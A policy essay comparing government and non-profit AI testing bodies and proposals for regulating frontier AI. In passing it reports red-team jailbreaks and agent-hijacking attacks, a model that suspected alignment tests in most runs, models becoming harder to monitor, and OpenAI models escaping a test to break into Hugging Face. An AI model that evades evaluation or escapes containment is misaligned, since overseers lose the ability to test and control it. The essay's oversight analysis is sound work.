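The US government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published two joint tests, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. The testers found that they could routinely get around Claude's built-in safeguards. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, and it is now called CAISSI.

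The staff were good at this work. In 2025 they found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. They combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

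The centre also compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, welcomed the report and warned against relying on foreign AI. The figures may well be right, but publishing them did not test the centre's independence because they suited the administration.

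That test came in 2026, when the centre stopped publishing. It also lost two directors, Collin Burns and Chris Fall. Fall left in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), at about the time of the Hugging Face break-in. According to ABC News, the centre still had no permanent leader by November, and the head of its parent institute was also its acting director.

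The White House seems to have become involved well before the autumn. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report by the news website The Information that in about April Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to both men. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

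The explanation is plausible, since the move could bring the centre's findings to the president's advisers sooner. But the move also places the testers under officials whose job is to carry out the president's policy, which is to leave safety largely to the companies. An informal reporting line adds another risk, because it leaves no clear record of who asked the testers to change a finding.

Publication matters most to a body without legal powers. OpenAI had every reason to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent once it learned of them, so the centre needed only to report them. But if a company disagreed with a finding or thought the fix too expensive, the centre could not order it to act. It could only warn the public, and it has now lost that option. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, by comparison, publishes its crash-test results, so a carmaker with a poor result may lose sales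 even if it has broken no rule.

The centre's skill is well documented up to 2025, but outsiders have no public record from which to judge whether its tests in 2026 changed any company's plans. Its staff may have privately prevented a dangerous release, or companies may have ignored them.

### The United Kingdom: the strongest testers, with access by consent

In 2023 the British government created an AI testing body with an initial £100 million, and in February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has access to government supercomputers. In 2025 it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It publishes Inspect, a free software toolkit that other governments, companies and researchers use to test models.

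The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on two years of tests. Its testers found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined, but these were becoming harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have described changes they made because of the institute's work. OpenAI received more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse and made a series of fixes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several attacks that government testers found. One used ciphers to disguise harmful requests, and another led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that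 attack.

These accounts are fairly good evidence, even though they come from companies that gain from appearing responsive, because each company described specific weaknesses in its own products. They also show how much the testers depended on their access. Anthropic gave testers early versions of its safeguards, documents explaining how these worked, and live scores from the software that screens conversations. A tester with only the public product would have had to guess why an attack failed and could easily have missed a more effective one.

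The institute has no legal right to any of this. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet given it the pre-release access they had promised at a summit the previous November. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it. Such a delay deprives the testers of their best chance to influence a release, even if they eventually see everything they ask for.

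In December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In its tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model does what its developers intend by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. The result is useful only if the model would behave the same way when nobody is testing it.

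A model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would, so the 96 per cent does not mean that this one was hiding anything. But it leaves testers with only about four runs in every 100 in which the model does not voice suspicion, too few for much of a comparison, and those runs might be unusual in other ways. Anthropic also found that the model voiced suspicion more often than its other recent models, and acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

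An environmental regulator can solve a similar problem by arriving unannounced. AI testers would need scenarios that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary work, or records of that work. Only the companies have those records, so the institute will probably depend more on their cooperation as models become better at recognising tests.

### The European Union: powers that arrived before the staff

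The European Commission's AI Office is the only body discussed here that can compel a company to hand over a frontier model. Its powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can first request documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a company complies, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

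A company that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm site WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Fortune reports that the Commission has also reserved the right to interview company staff during investigations.

The office's staffing is harder to establish because published figures cover different groups. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the unit that evaluates advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament before August that the whole office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that most of that unit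 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure of 71 for the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance.

The figures of 36 and 71 are compatible if about 35 people work on compliance. The gap between 36 and "over 40" may reflect departures, vacancies or different ways of counting. On any of these figures, the unit that has to understand the models is less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff, although only the unit has legal duties.

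Campaigners have used the figure of 36 officials to argue for a larger office. A Czech news site reported it alongside an open letter in which eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030 (AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026)). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the same target, from a report by the think tank Pour Demain, as a minimum for supervising general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units.

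The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units during 2027, which would bring them to roughly 110, well short of either target. Neither target is based on measuring how much work an official can do, and the groups that proposed them want strict enforcement. The Commission may also struggle to fill the posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had €46.5 million, less than half of what the British institute started with, and had lost at least two people to the institute that year.

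Lawfare also compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger and could draw on the Commission's years of experience in competition cases. The AI Office has no comparable experience behind it, and few outside organisations are qualified to evaluate a frontier model for it.

The office nevertheless used its powers quickly. Lawfare had asked whether the office would request information routinely or only in exceptional cases. On 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, the office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models. Companies whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions about their duties to test for and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a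 lead scientific adviser to support testing.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the AI Office's approach before August "very cooperative" and sees the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to be ready. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so it has an interest in persuading them that they need help. But its clients' experience is one of the few sources on how the office deals with companies in private.

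The Hugging Face break-in exposed a legal gap that more staff would not have filled. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times described the case as a murky area for enforcement for this reason. Commission guidelines from 2025 support applying the Act, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and companies must manage systemic risks throughout that life. The office would have to defend that reading if a company challenged it in court.

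By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The British institute could study that problem directly, but it could not demand the companies' records as the Commission could. The Commission, however, needs people who can tell whether the companies' answers are complete.

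In a separate open letter in November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others identified the same weakness, that the most demanding duties under the AI Act rest on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a company used and what its tests found. They also urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market.

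In its first four months of enforcement, the office's known achievement was making companies answer questions. This is a reasonable first step. Some companies may have improved their documents or safeguards because they expected the questions, but nobody has yet published evidence that any did. The office also has conflicting purposes, since the European Commission tasks it with both promoting European AI and enforcing the rules.

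### New York: reporting duties and a first employee

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, register with a new state office and send that office quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks. The state planned to begin registration in November 2026 and enforcement in January 2027. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher figure is about a hundredth of the maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

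The office announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026. Gilman, the deputy director, is a technology lawyer who was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A compliance lawyer is well qualified to set up a reporting system and notice missing documents, but reading a quarterly risk assessment critically also requires someone who could have done the tests behind it.

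Gilman came from a company that does not train frontier models, so the appointment carried less risk of divided loyalty than hiring from OpenAI or Anthropic would have, but it also brought less knowledge of what those companies do. The office will produce annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. This work will show whether it can do more than collect the information companies send.

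Even a very small office can use a reporting duty. A company that hides an incident breaks the law, so an employee who reveals it gives the state a case that does not depend on technical judgement. In September the state attorney general's office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. A similar California law, passed in 2025, requires developers to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days.

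Federal opposition could weaken both states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The New York office is likely to begin enforcement with few staff and at risk of a federal lawsuit.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some of the most informative published work on frontier AI has come from outside government. METR, an American non-profit, tests what AI systems can do on their own. It does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. It therefore avoids the Gujarat auditors' most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on the companies for access to their systems.

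On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that this conclusion was correct, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR and Anthropic could agree on the rating because a model may be safe for any of several reasons: it can't cause a catastrophe, its developer's safeguards can stop it, or its training has left it with no tendency to try. METR relied mainly on the limits of the models' abilities. Each new generation is more capable, so METR's agreement about the July models gives little reassurance about later ones. A company that wanted the same rating for a much more capable model would need stronger safeguards or better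 evidence that the model wouldn't try to cause a catastrophe.

METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This matters because the public could read the same reassuring conclusion whether a company's methods were good or poor at detecting high risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high, and that a company reports a low risk 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low. If its methods would miss a high risk 80 per cent of the time, a report of low risk reduces the chance of high risk only to about 17 per cent. If they would miss it 20 per cent of the time, the same report reduces the chance to 5 per cent.

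After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The effect of access is unusually clear here because the same experts reviewed both the published evidence and the fuller evidence. An equally skilled reviewer who saw only the published evidence would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

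The public could not see the examples, but METR could still report that they had made its judgement more pessimistic. Such a statement is useful only if the company cannot remove it along with the examples, and if readers have reason to trust the reviewer.

In 2025, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and agreed that the risk was very low. METR's harsher language in 2026 makes it less likely that it was becoming friendlier to the company as they worked together. But the 2026 review came about three months after the date of the assessment, and METR had no power to require better monitoring, so Anthropic could correct the weaknesses, dispute them or leave them alone.

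OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models in 2025 provides better evidence of change. Anyone would be able to download these models, so OpenAI first tested how dangerous they would become if someone retrained them for harm. It asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. OpenAI reported that it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. It ran new analyses and clarified its account of the results before releasing the models.

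### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Evaluators' access and publication rights used to vary with each agreement. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve the report before publication. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced more permanent arrangements with better terms for evaluators.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
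|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each |
| Publication | No company veto | Independent publication |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

*An update on independent evaluators* describes Anthropic's terms, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, which shows that a company can offer one reviewer generous terms without making them its general policy.

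The breadth of access may matter more than the publication terms. An evaluator with access like an employee's can notice a problem that nobody asked it to investigate, whereas one confined to an agreed scope can miss a danger outside it, however rigorous its work, much as the FAA did with MCAS. OpenAI's arrangement has a different advantage, since four organisations with different methods are less likely to miss the same problem. Apollo Research, for example, is known for testing whether models deceive their users, while Goodfire studies models' internal workings.

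Redactions are sometimes necessary, because a full account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, or of how to get past a company's monitoring, could help an attacker. But "confidential information" can also include facts that are merely embarrassing or useful to a competitor. Delays are also a problem, because a company can release a new model before the findings about the old one are published. Evaluators could reduce both problems by reporting how much a company removed, whether the removals affected their conclusions, and how long the company asked them to wait.

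Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work for a government agency but sit inside a large bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to review its supervision of banks. The review, completed in 2009, found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they watched, and one employee said that signs of capture appeared within weeks of starting the job. People who share an office with a company's staff and need their help every day may become reluctant to press an unwelcome point.

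Bank examiners also have legal powers. A bank cannot ask them to leave, and their agency can order it to change its practices. Anthropic and OpenAI could presumably decline to renew their arrangements, though doing so soon after a critical report would look bad. METR published its critical review five days after Anthropic announced the new terms, which is encouraging, but METR must have done most of the work beforehand, so the review is not evidence of how its staff will behave after a year inside the company.

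METR now works inside both companies. If its agreements let it use what it learns, it could recognise weak practices by comparing the two companies, as bank supervisors do with banks. But this access also gives a single non-profit a great deal of influence over what the public knows about two of the most important AI developers, and a flaw in METR's methods may affect both companies' results.

### Comparing the bodies

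None of these bodies combines strong technical staff, dependable access, legal power and independence.

| Body | Skill | Access | Legal power | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Strong but poorly funded | Voluntary | None over companies | Weak since 2026 |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | Strongest of the government bodies | Voluntary, sometimes extensive | None over companies | Still publishes, but needs companies' goodwill |
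| AI Office (European Union) | Technical staff, but few for its duties | Can demand it | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal | Part of a body that also promotes AI |
| New York's office | One lawyer at first | Companies' reports | Civil penalties from 2027 | Untested |
| METR | Strong | By agreement, very broad at Anthropic | None | Takes no payment; companies can redact |

Each of the three national or European bodies belongs to a department that also promotes the technology industry. The same dual role contributed to the failures before Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon. It has not stopped the British institute from publishing unwelcome findings about leading companies, so it does not make a regulator useless. But the institute's voluntary arrangements with companies would not protect it if ministers decided that such findings were bad for investment.

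Companies are known to have changed their behaviour after outside scrutiny in three cases: OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards, and OpenAI improved its analysis of gpt-oss. Each time, skilled outsiders had enough access to find a specific problem, and the company could fix it without giving up a product. Skill and access were enough because the company also wanted the problem fixed. None of these cases shows what a company would do if the remedy were to delay or abandon a release.

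Where no change is visible, what is missing varies from case to case. CAISSI may have influenced companies in private, but it can no longer use publicity to press one that refuses. METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but it could not require more. The AI Office can require more, but it has few people to judge what it receives, and the law on testing before release is unsettled. It has also had only four months to enforce its rules, which is too short to call its enforcement a failure. New York has not started enforcing its law.

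No study yet measures whether any of these bodies has reduced harm. Researchers would need to know how much harm would have occurred without them, and there is no comparable group of untested frontier companies. Each body has also examined few models, and much of what it found is secret. The published figure that comes closest to measuring safety is the time needed to find a biological jailbreak, which rose from minutes to hours. It is unclear how much of that improvement came from government testers, because companies were strengthening their safeguards for reasons of their own. The figure also measures how hard an expert has to work to get past a safeguard, not how many people have tried to build a weapon or how close they came.

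## Which failure matters most for advanced AI, and when expertise prevents it

Governments cannot guard equally well against every regulatory failure. For example, the power to stop a release overnight makes a regulator less likely to do nothing, but it also lets the regulator do more damage if it misunderstands the technology. What a government should add to its regulator first therefore depends on which failure would be worst.

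### Comparing the three failures

| | Harmful rule | Inaction | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Years of lost benefits, or lasting control of AI by a few companies or a government | A catastrophe that a rule would have prevented | The same catastrophe, after official reassurance |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Usually, though slowly | A late rule cannot undo the harm | A late rule cannot undo the harm |
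| How soon would anyone notice? | Companies object at once, but lost benefits may stay hidden | Often early, because the rule is visibly missing | Often only after harm, because the paperwork looks complete |
| Who could correct it? | Legislatures and courts, with industry pressing them | Legislatures, if they act in time | People able to check the companies' claims |

On these tests, deference seems the most dangerous failure for frontier AI at present, with inaction close behind. Deference is harder to notice than the absence of an AI law, because a law that leaves the important judgements to companies still produces reports and audits. People may not look for the gap until something goes wrong. Harmful rules come third because somebody with money and lawyers usually notices them quickly. They would come first if a rule gave one company or government control over AI that nobody could later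 undo.

The case for treating inaction as the most important failure is mostly about time. Even a law that defers to companies creates an office and a record of incidents, and a later legislature can tighten it. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that Congress has already failed to act on social media and foreign interference online. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. If AI systems may soon improve themselves with little human help, a good rule that comes two years late could do very little good.

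Those who fear deference most reply that a weak law can satisfy the political demand for a strong one. A legislature that has passed a weak safety act may consider the matter closed, and companies can point to the act when critics ask for more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders in September that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They asked Congress to make government, not the companies, responsible for setting them.

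### The case for fearing harmful rules most

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* accepts that frontier AI needs governing but argues against a single central regulator. Developers change their models almost weekly, so a rule written for one version may not fit the next. A threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will, within a few years, also cover models from much smaller firms, which may be unable to comply. Ball would regulate companies' overall practices instead of individual models.

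*Law Proofing the Future* adds that agencies rarely revise their rules, because rulemaking is slow and invites lawsuits. A mistaken rule can therefore outlast the technology it was written for and lock in early designs. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety rules are open to capture by organisations with an economic stake in the industry. A large developer may welcome licences and audits because it can afford costs that would put a start-up out of business.

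The most serious version of this worry is political. An office that decides who may release a frontier model could reward companies that please the government and punish those that don't. The Burns episode makes this danger concrete. If officials really dropped a qualified candidate for having worked at Anthropic, they might also delay that company's models for reasons unrelated to safety. A government that controlled the most capable AI systems through such an office might also be hard to remove from power.

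*Law Proofing the Future* would rely mainly on general law, such as the right to sue for harm. This works well when a company can pay for the harm it causes. But a company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a twentieth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough about the largest risks. A court also can't act until harm has occurred, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

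### What the disagreement turns on

People who agree about how competent regulators are can still reach opposite conclusions about a safety rule, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs society $50 billion a year in delayed products and paperwork, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The rule is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1 per cent should therefore reject the rule even if it would eliminate the danger, while someone who puts it at 5 per cent should accept the rule even if it would remove only a fifth of the danger.

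Beliefs about testing matter almost as much. If a model can detect when it is being tested, a rule that depends on tests removes little danger and most of the $50 billion is wasted. Beliefs about repeal matter too, because a useless rule costs $100 billion if legislators fix it within two years but $1 trillion if it lasts for twenty. Critics who expect rules to become entrenched are therefore not persuaded by the argument that a bad rule, unlike a catastrophe, can be reversed.

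Technical expertise can help regulators with tests and with noticing when a rule has stopped working. It cannot settle whether companies or governments are the more dangerous holders of power, and some rules are harmful for reasons other than ignorance. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged an early draft called the Great American AI Act to be the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but net-negative as written because it would have overridden so many state AI laws, a problem that hiring engineers would not have fixed.

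### How deference passes for regulation

State laws show how easily regulation can become deference to developers. After a controversial California bill that put more weight on liability, legislators in several states turned to transparency and required large developers to publish their own safety protocols, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around this approach.

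Suppose a company promises in its framework to release a model only if the remaining risk is "acceptable". The company defines "acceptable", designs the tests, runs them and concludes that the model passes. It publishes the framework and a summary of the results on time. A state official can confirm that every document exists without knowing whether the model is safe.

Such laws do have some value. If a company breaks a promise it has published, its employees have something definite to report, and rivals may copy the better frameworks. Publication also shows a future regulator which practices companies already consider feasible. But the public may believe that the state has checked the model when it has only reviewed the company's documents.

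Requiring an outside audit helps only if the auditor is free to disagree with the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that in early December a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Such a short deadline favours auditors who already work for the companies, and the order will do little if the companies choose their auditors and decide what the public sees.

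### Hiring experts and borrowing them

The ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Frontier companies advertise research jobs at salaries well above $300,000, and share grants can be worth more than the salary. Closing some of this gap should attract more applicants and keep staff longer. It should also make a later industry job less tempting, since patent examiners favoured their future employers most when private jobs were plentiful. At $400,000 each, 100 specialists would cost $40 million a year, which is four times the American testing centre's budget but small for a national safety programme.

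Governments can also use special hiring powers to skip the usual competition and appoint people in weeks. This suits a field where good candidates have other offers, but it also makes it easy for politicians to install loyal supporters, particularly if the posts have weak job protection. Higher pay doesn't remove the conflict of interest when a recruit still holds shares in a former employer, but a government that pays market salaries can reasonably insist that recruits sell them.

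Borrowing staff from companies is cheaper and brings the most current knowledge, but it combines the two career problems, since a borrowed engineer's past employer is usually also the next one. SEC reviewers were less likely to catch errors their old firm had missed, even though they had left it for good. Someone who will return to the company in a year, and whose promotion depends on managers there, has a much stronger reason to be lenient with it.

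The supervisors who rescued the ninth thrift district were also on loan, but from other public bodies. Universities, national laboratories and foreign testing institutes could lend staff to an AI office on similar terms. Company engineers could still brief the testers without joining them.

### Government laboratories and industry fees

A government with its own laboratory can repeat companies' experiments and use classified weapons knowledge that companies lack. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required the Department of Energy to test AI systems before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department already runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

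Supporters of private testing doubt that a public laboratory can keep up. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, objects to the idea that Congress should simply pay the government's testing centre to run the tests, because the tests do not exist yet. That is partly true, but a private firm would have to invent them too. The British institute's Inspect toolkit, which companies use, suggests that a well-funded public body can do some of this work.

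The small number of frontier developers also favours a public laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. It also warns that a requirement to pass tests before release constrains developers only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up with new models.

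A company can capture a laboratory by controlling its access. If the company supplies the model, the tools and the engineers who explain them, testers may gradually come to examine whatever the company finds convenient to show. Giving government testers a legal right to the same access as the company's own safety staff would reduce this danger, as long as they also choose their own tests.

Industry fees could pay for all this without a yearly fight over the budget. The FDA's experience suggests that deadlines attached to fees do more harm than the money itself. Frontier AI adds another problem, because so few companies would pay the fees. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue in the years before the bank failed, according to a 2010 review by two federal inspectors general, and thrifts could switch regulators if they disliked the one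 they had. If five AI companies paid equal shares, each would supply 20 per cent of the fee revenue.

A fee is safer if the law fixes it by formula and a company cannot escape it by moving its headquarters or choosing another supervisor. The office should also receive the same amount whether or not it approves a model. An office that expects its income to grow with the industry may still become reluctant to slow the industry down, so Congress would do better to fund part of the budget from taxes.

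### Licensed private evaluators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) try to solve two problems. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements. The second is that leaving those requirements to industry creates a democratic deficit, because choices about acceptable risk should be made by people whom voters can remove. In their scheme, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy regulatory services from one of these regulators.

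For example, a government might set a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars. One private regulator might use written rules to meet it, and another might use software that samples driving data continuously. The government would audit whether both met the limit and could refuse a licence to any that didn't. Hadfield and Clark expect competition between private regulators to produce better tools, which they think the public sector is unlikely to build.

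Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that opts in to oversight by a private body, and meets that body's heightened standard of care, is protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Government would authorise and oversee several competing bodies. An opt-in scheme is easier to pass and limits the damage from a bad private regulator, because companies can stay out. But the most reckless developer can stay out too, and people harmed by misuse of a participating developer's models have less chance of compensation. The Washington Examiner piece supports private verification but argues that catastrophic risks are too serious for oversight to be optional.

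Both proposals have backers with a stake in them. Clark works for Anthropic. Ball is a fellow at Fathom, whose chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and called for a competitive market of independent verifiers. These interests are a reason to look closely at who would hire the evaluators, but not to reject the idea. Hadfield and Clark first published a version of it in 2019.

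An evaluator that a company picks and pays has the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. Credit-rating agencies also had this reason when they gave top grades to mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, because the banks selling the securities paid for the ratings and could try another agency. An AI evaluator with five possible clients would find it very hard to offend one of them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to companies, it could remove this reason to be lenient.

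Catastrophes create a further difficulty for Hadfield and Clark, because governments can measure accident rates but not the rate of catastrophes that have not happened. A private regulator that overlooks a serious danger has the same perfect record as a careful one until a disaster happens. Officials would have to judge each regulator's methods instead, which takes much the same expertise as judging the AI companies. Many lawmakers are not yet ready to do this. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while legislators are still learning what evaluators do.

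### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, a company cannot sell its product until it has run experiments that meet a required standard and a government has accepted the results. The company bears the burden of uncertainty, because inconclusive evidence keeps the product off the market. Frances Kelsey held back thalidomide in this way, and in Tai's model the same burden pushes companies to produce better evidence.

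In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell are cautious about using FDA-style approval for AI. They find the product hard to define because, unlike a pill, a model may change after approval as its developer updates it, and other companies may build new tools around it. Nobody can assign reliable odds to AI's possible harms, which may also spread well beyond the person using the system. They recommend learning from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests, which could make approval more workable later.

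Approval at release can also come too late. OpenAI had not yet released the models that attacked Hugging Face, so an approval rule for AI would need to cover powerful models that a company uses only internally.

Requiring approval also gives companies a new reason to capture the regulator, because one decision can be worth billions. A company that helps design the required experiments can favour ones its own models pass. It can then cite the approval as proof of safety, and the officials who granted it may be slow to admit a mistake. Officials who had no part in the original decision should therefore monitor models after release.

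### Four American proposals

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, and Anthropic had circulated a fourth draft. None is law, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Hashim and colleagues note that all three congressional bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and that none would override stronger state laws.

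| Proposal | Who judges the evidence | Who pays the evaluator | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private evaluators | The developer | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations and the regulator | Unclear | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government | The Commerce Secretary |
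| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | The developer may | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version sorted developers into three groups by size and required only the largest, about five companies, to retain a licensed evaluator. An official in the Commerce Department would license the evaluators, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation says the July bill also let the federal government suspend a model's development or deployment.

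The July penalties were heavy enough to matter, since a three-month violation could cost about $90 million. But Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Without a public standard, an evaluator may end up checking a company against the company's own framework. If the company also chooses and pays the evaluator, the bill would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, although the government could still intervene by blocking a model.

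Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would effectively formalise the Trump administration's current approach, though companies would find it harder to withdraw from a statutory process than a voluntary one. The Act relies on independent verification organisations to examine the models. Much would depend on who hires them, because a regulator that reads only their reports could have the power to refuse a release without being able to tell when it should.

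The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest in limiting deference to companies. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use, and models would have to meet government standards. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in a statement released with the bill's outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so passing a test would not end a company's responsibility.

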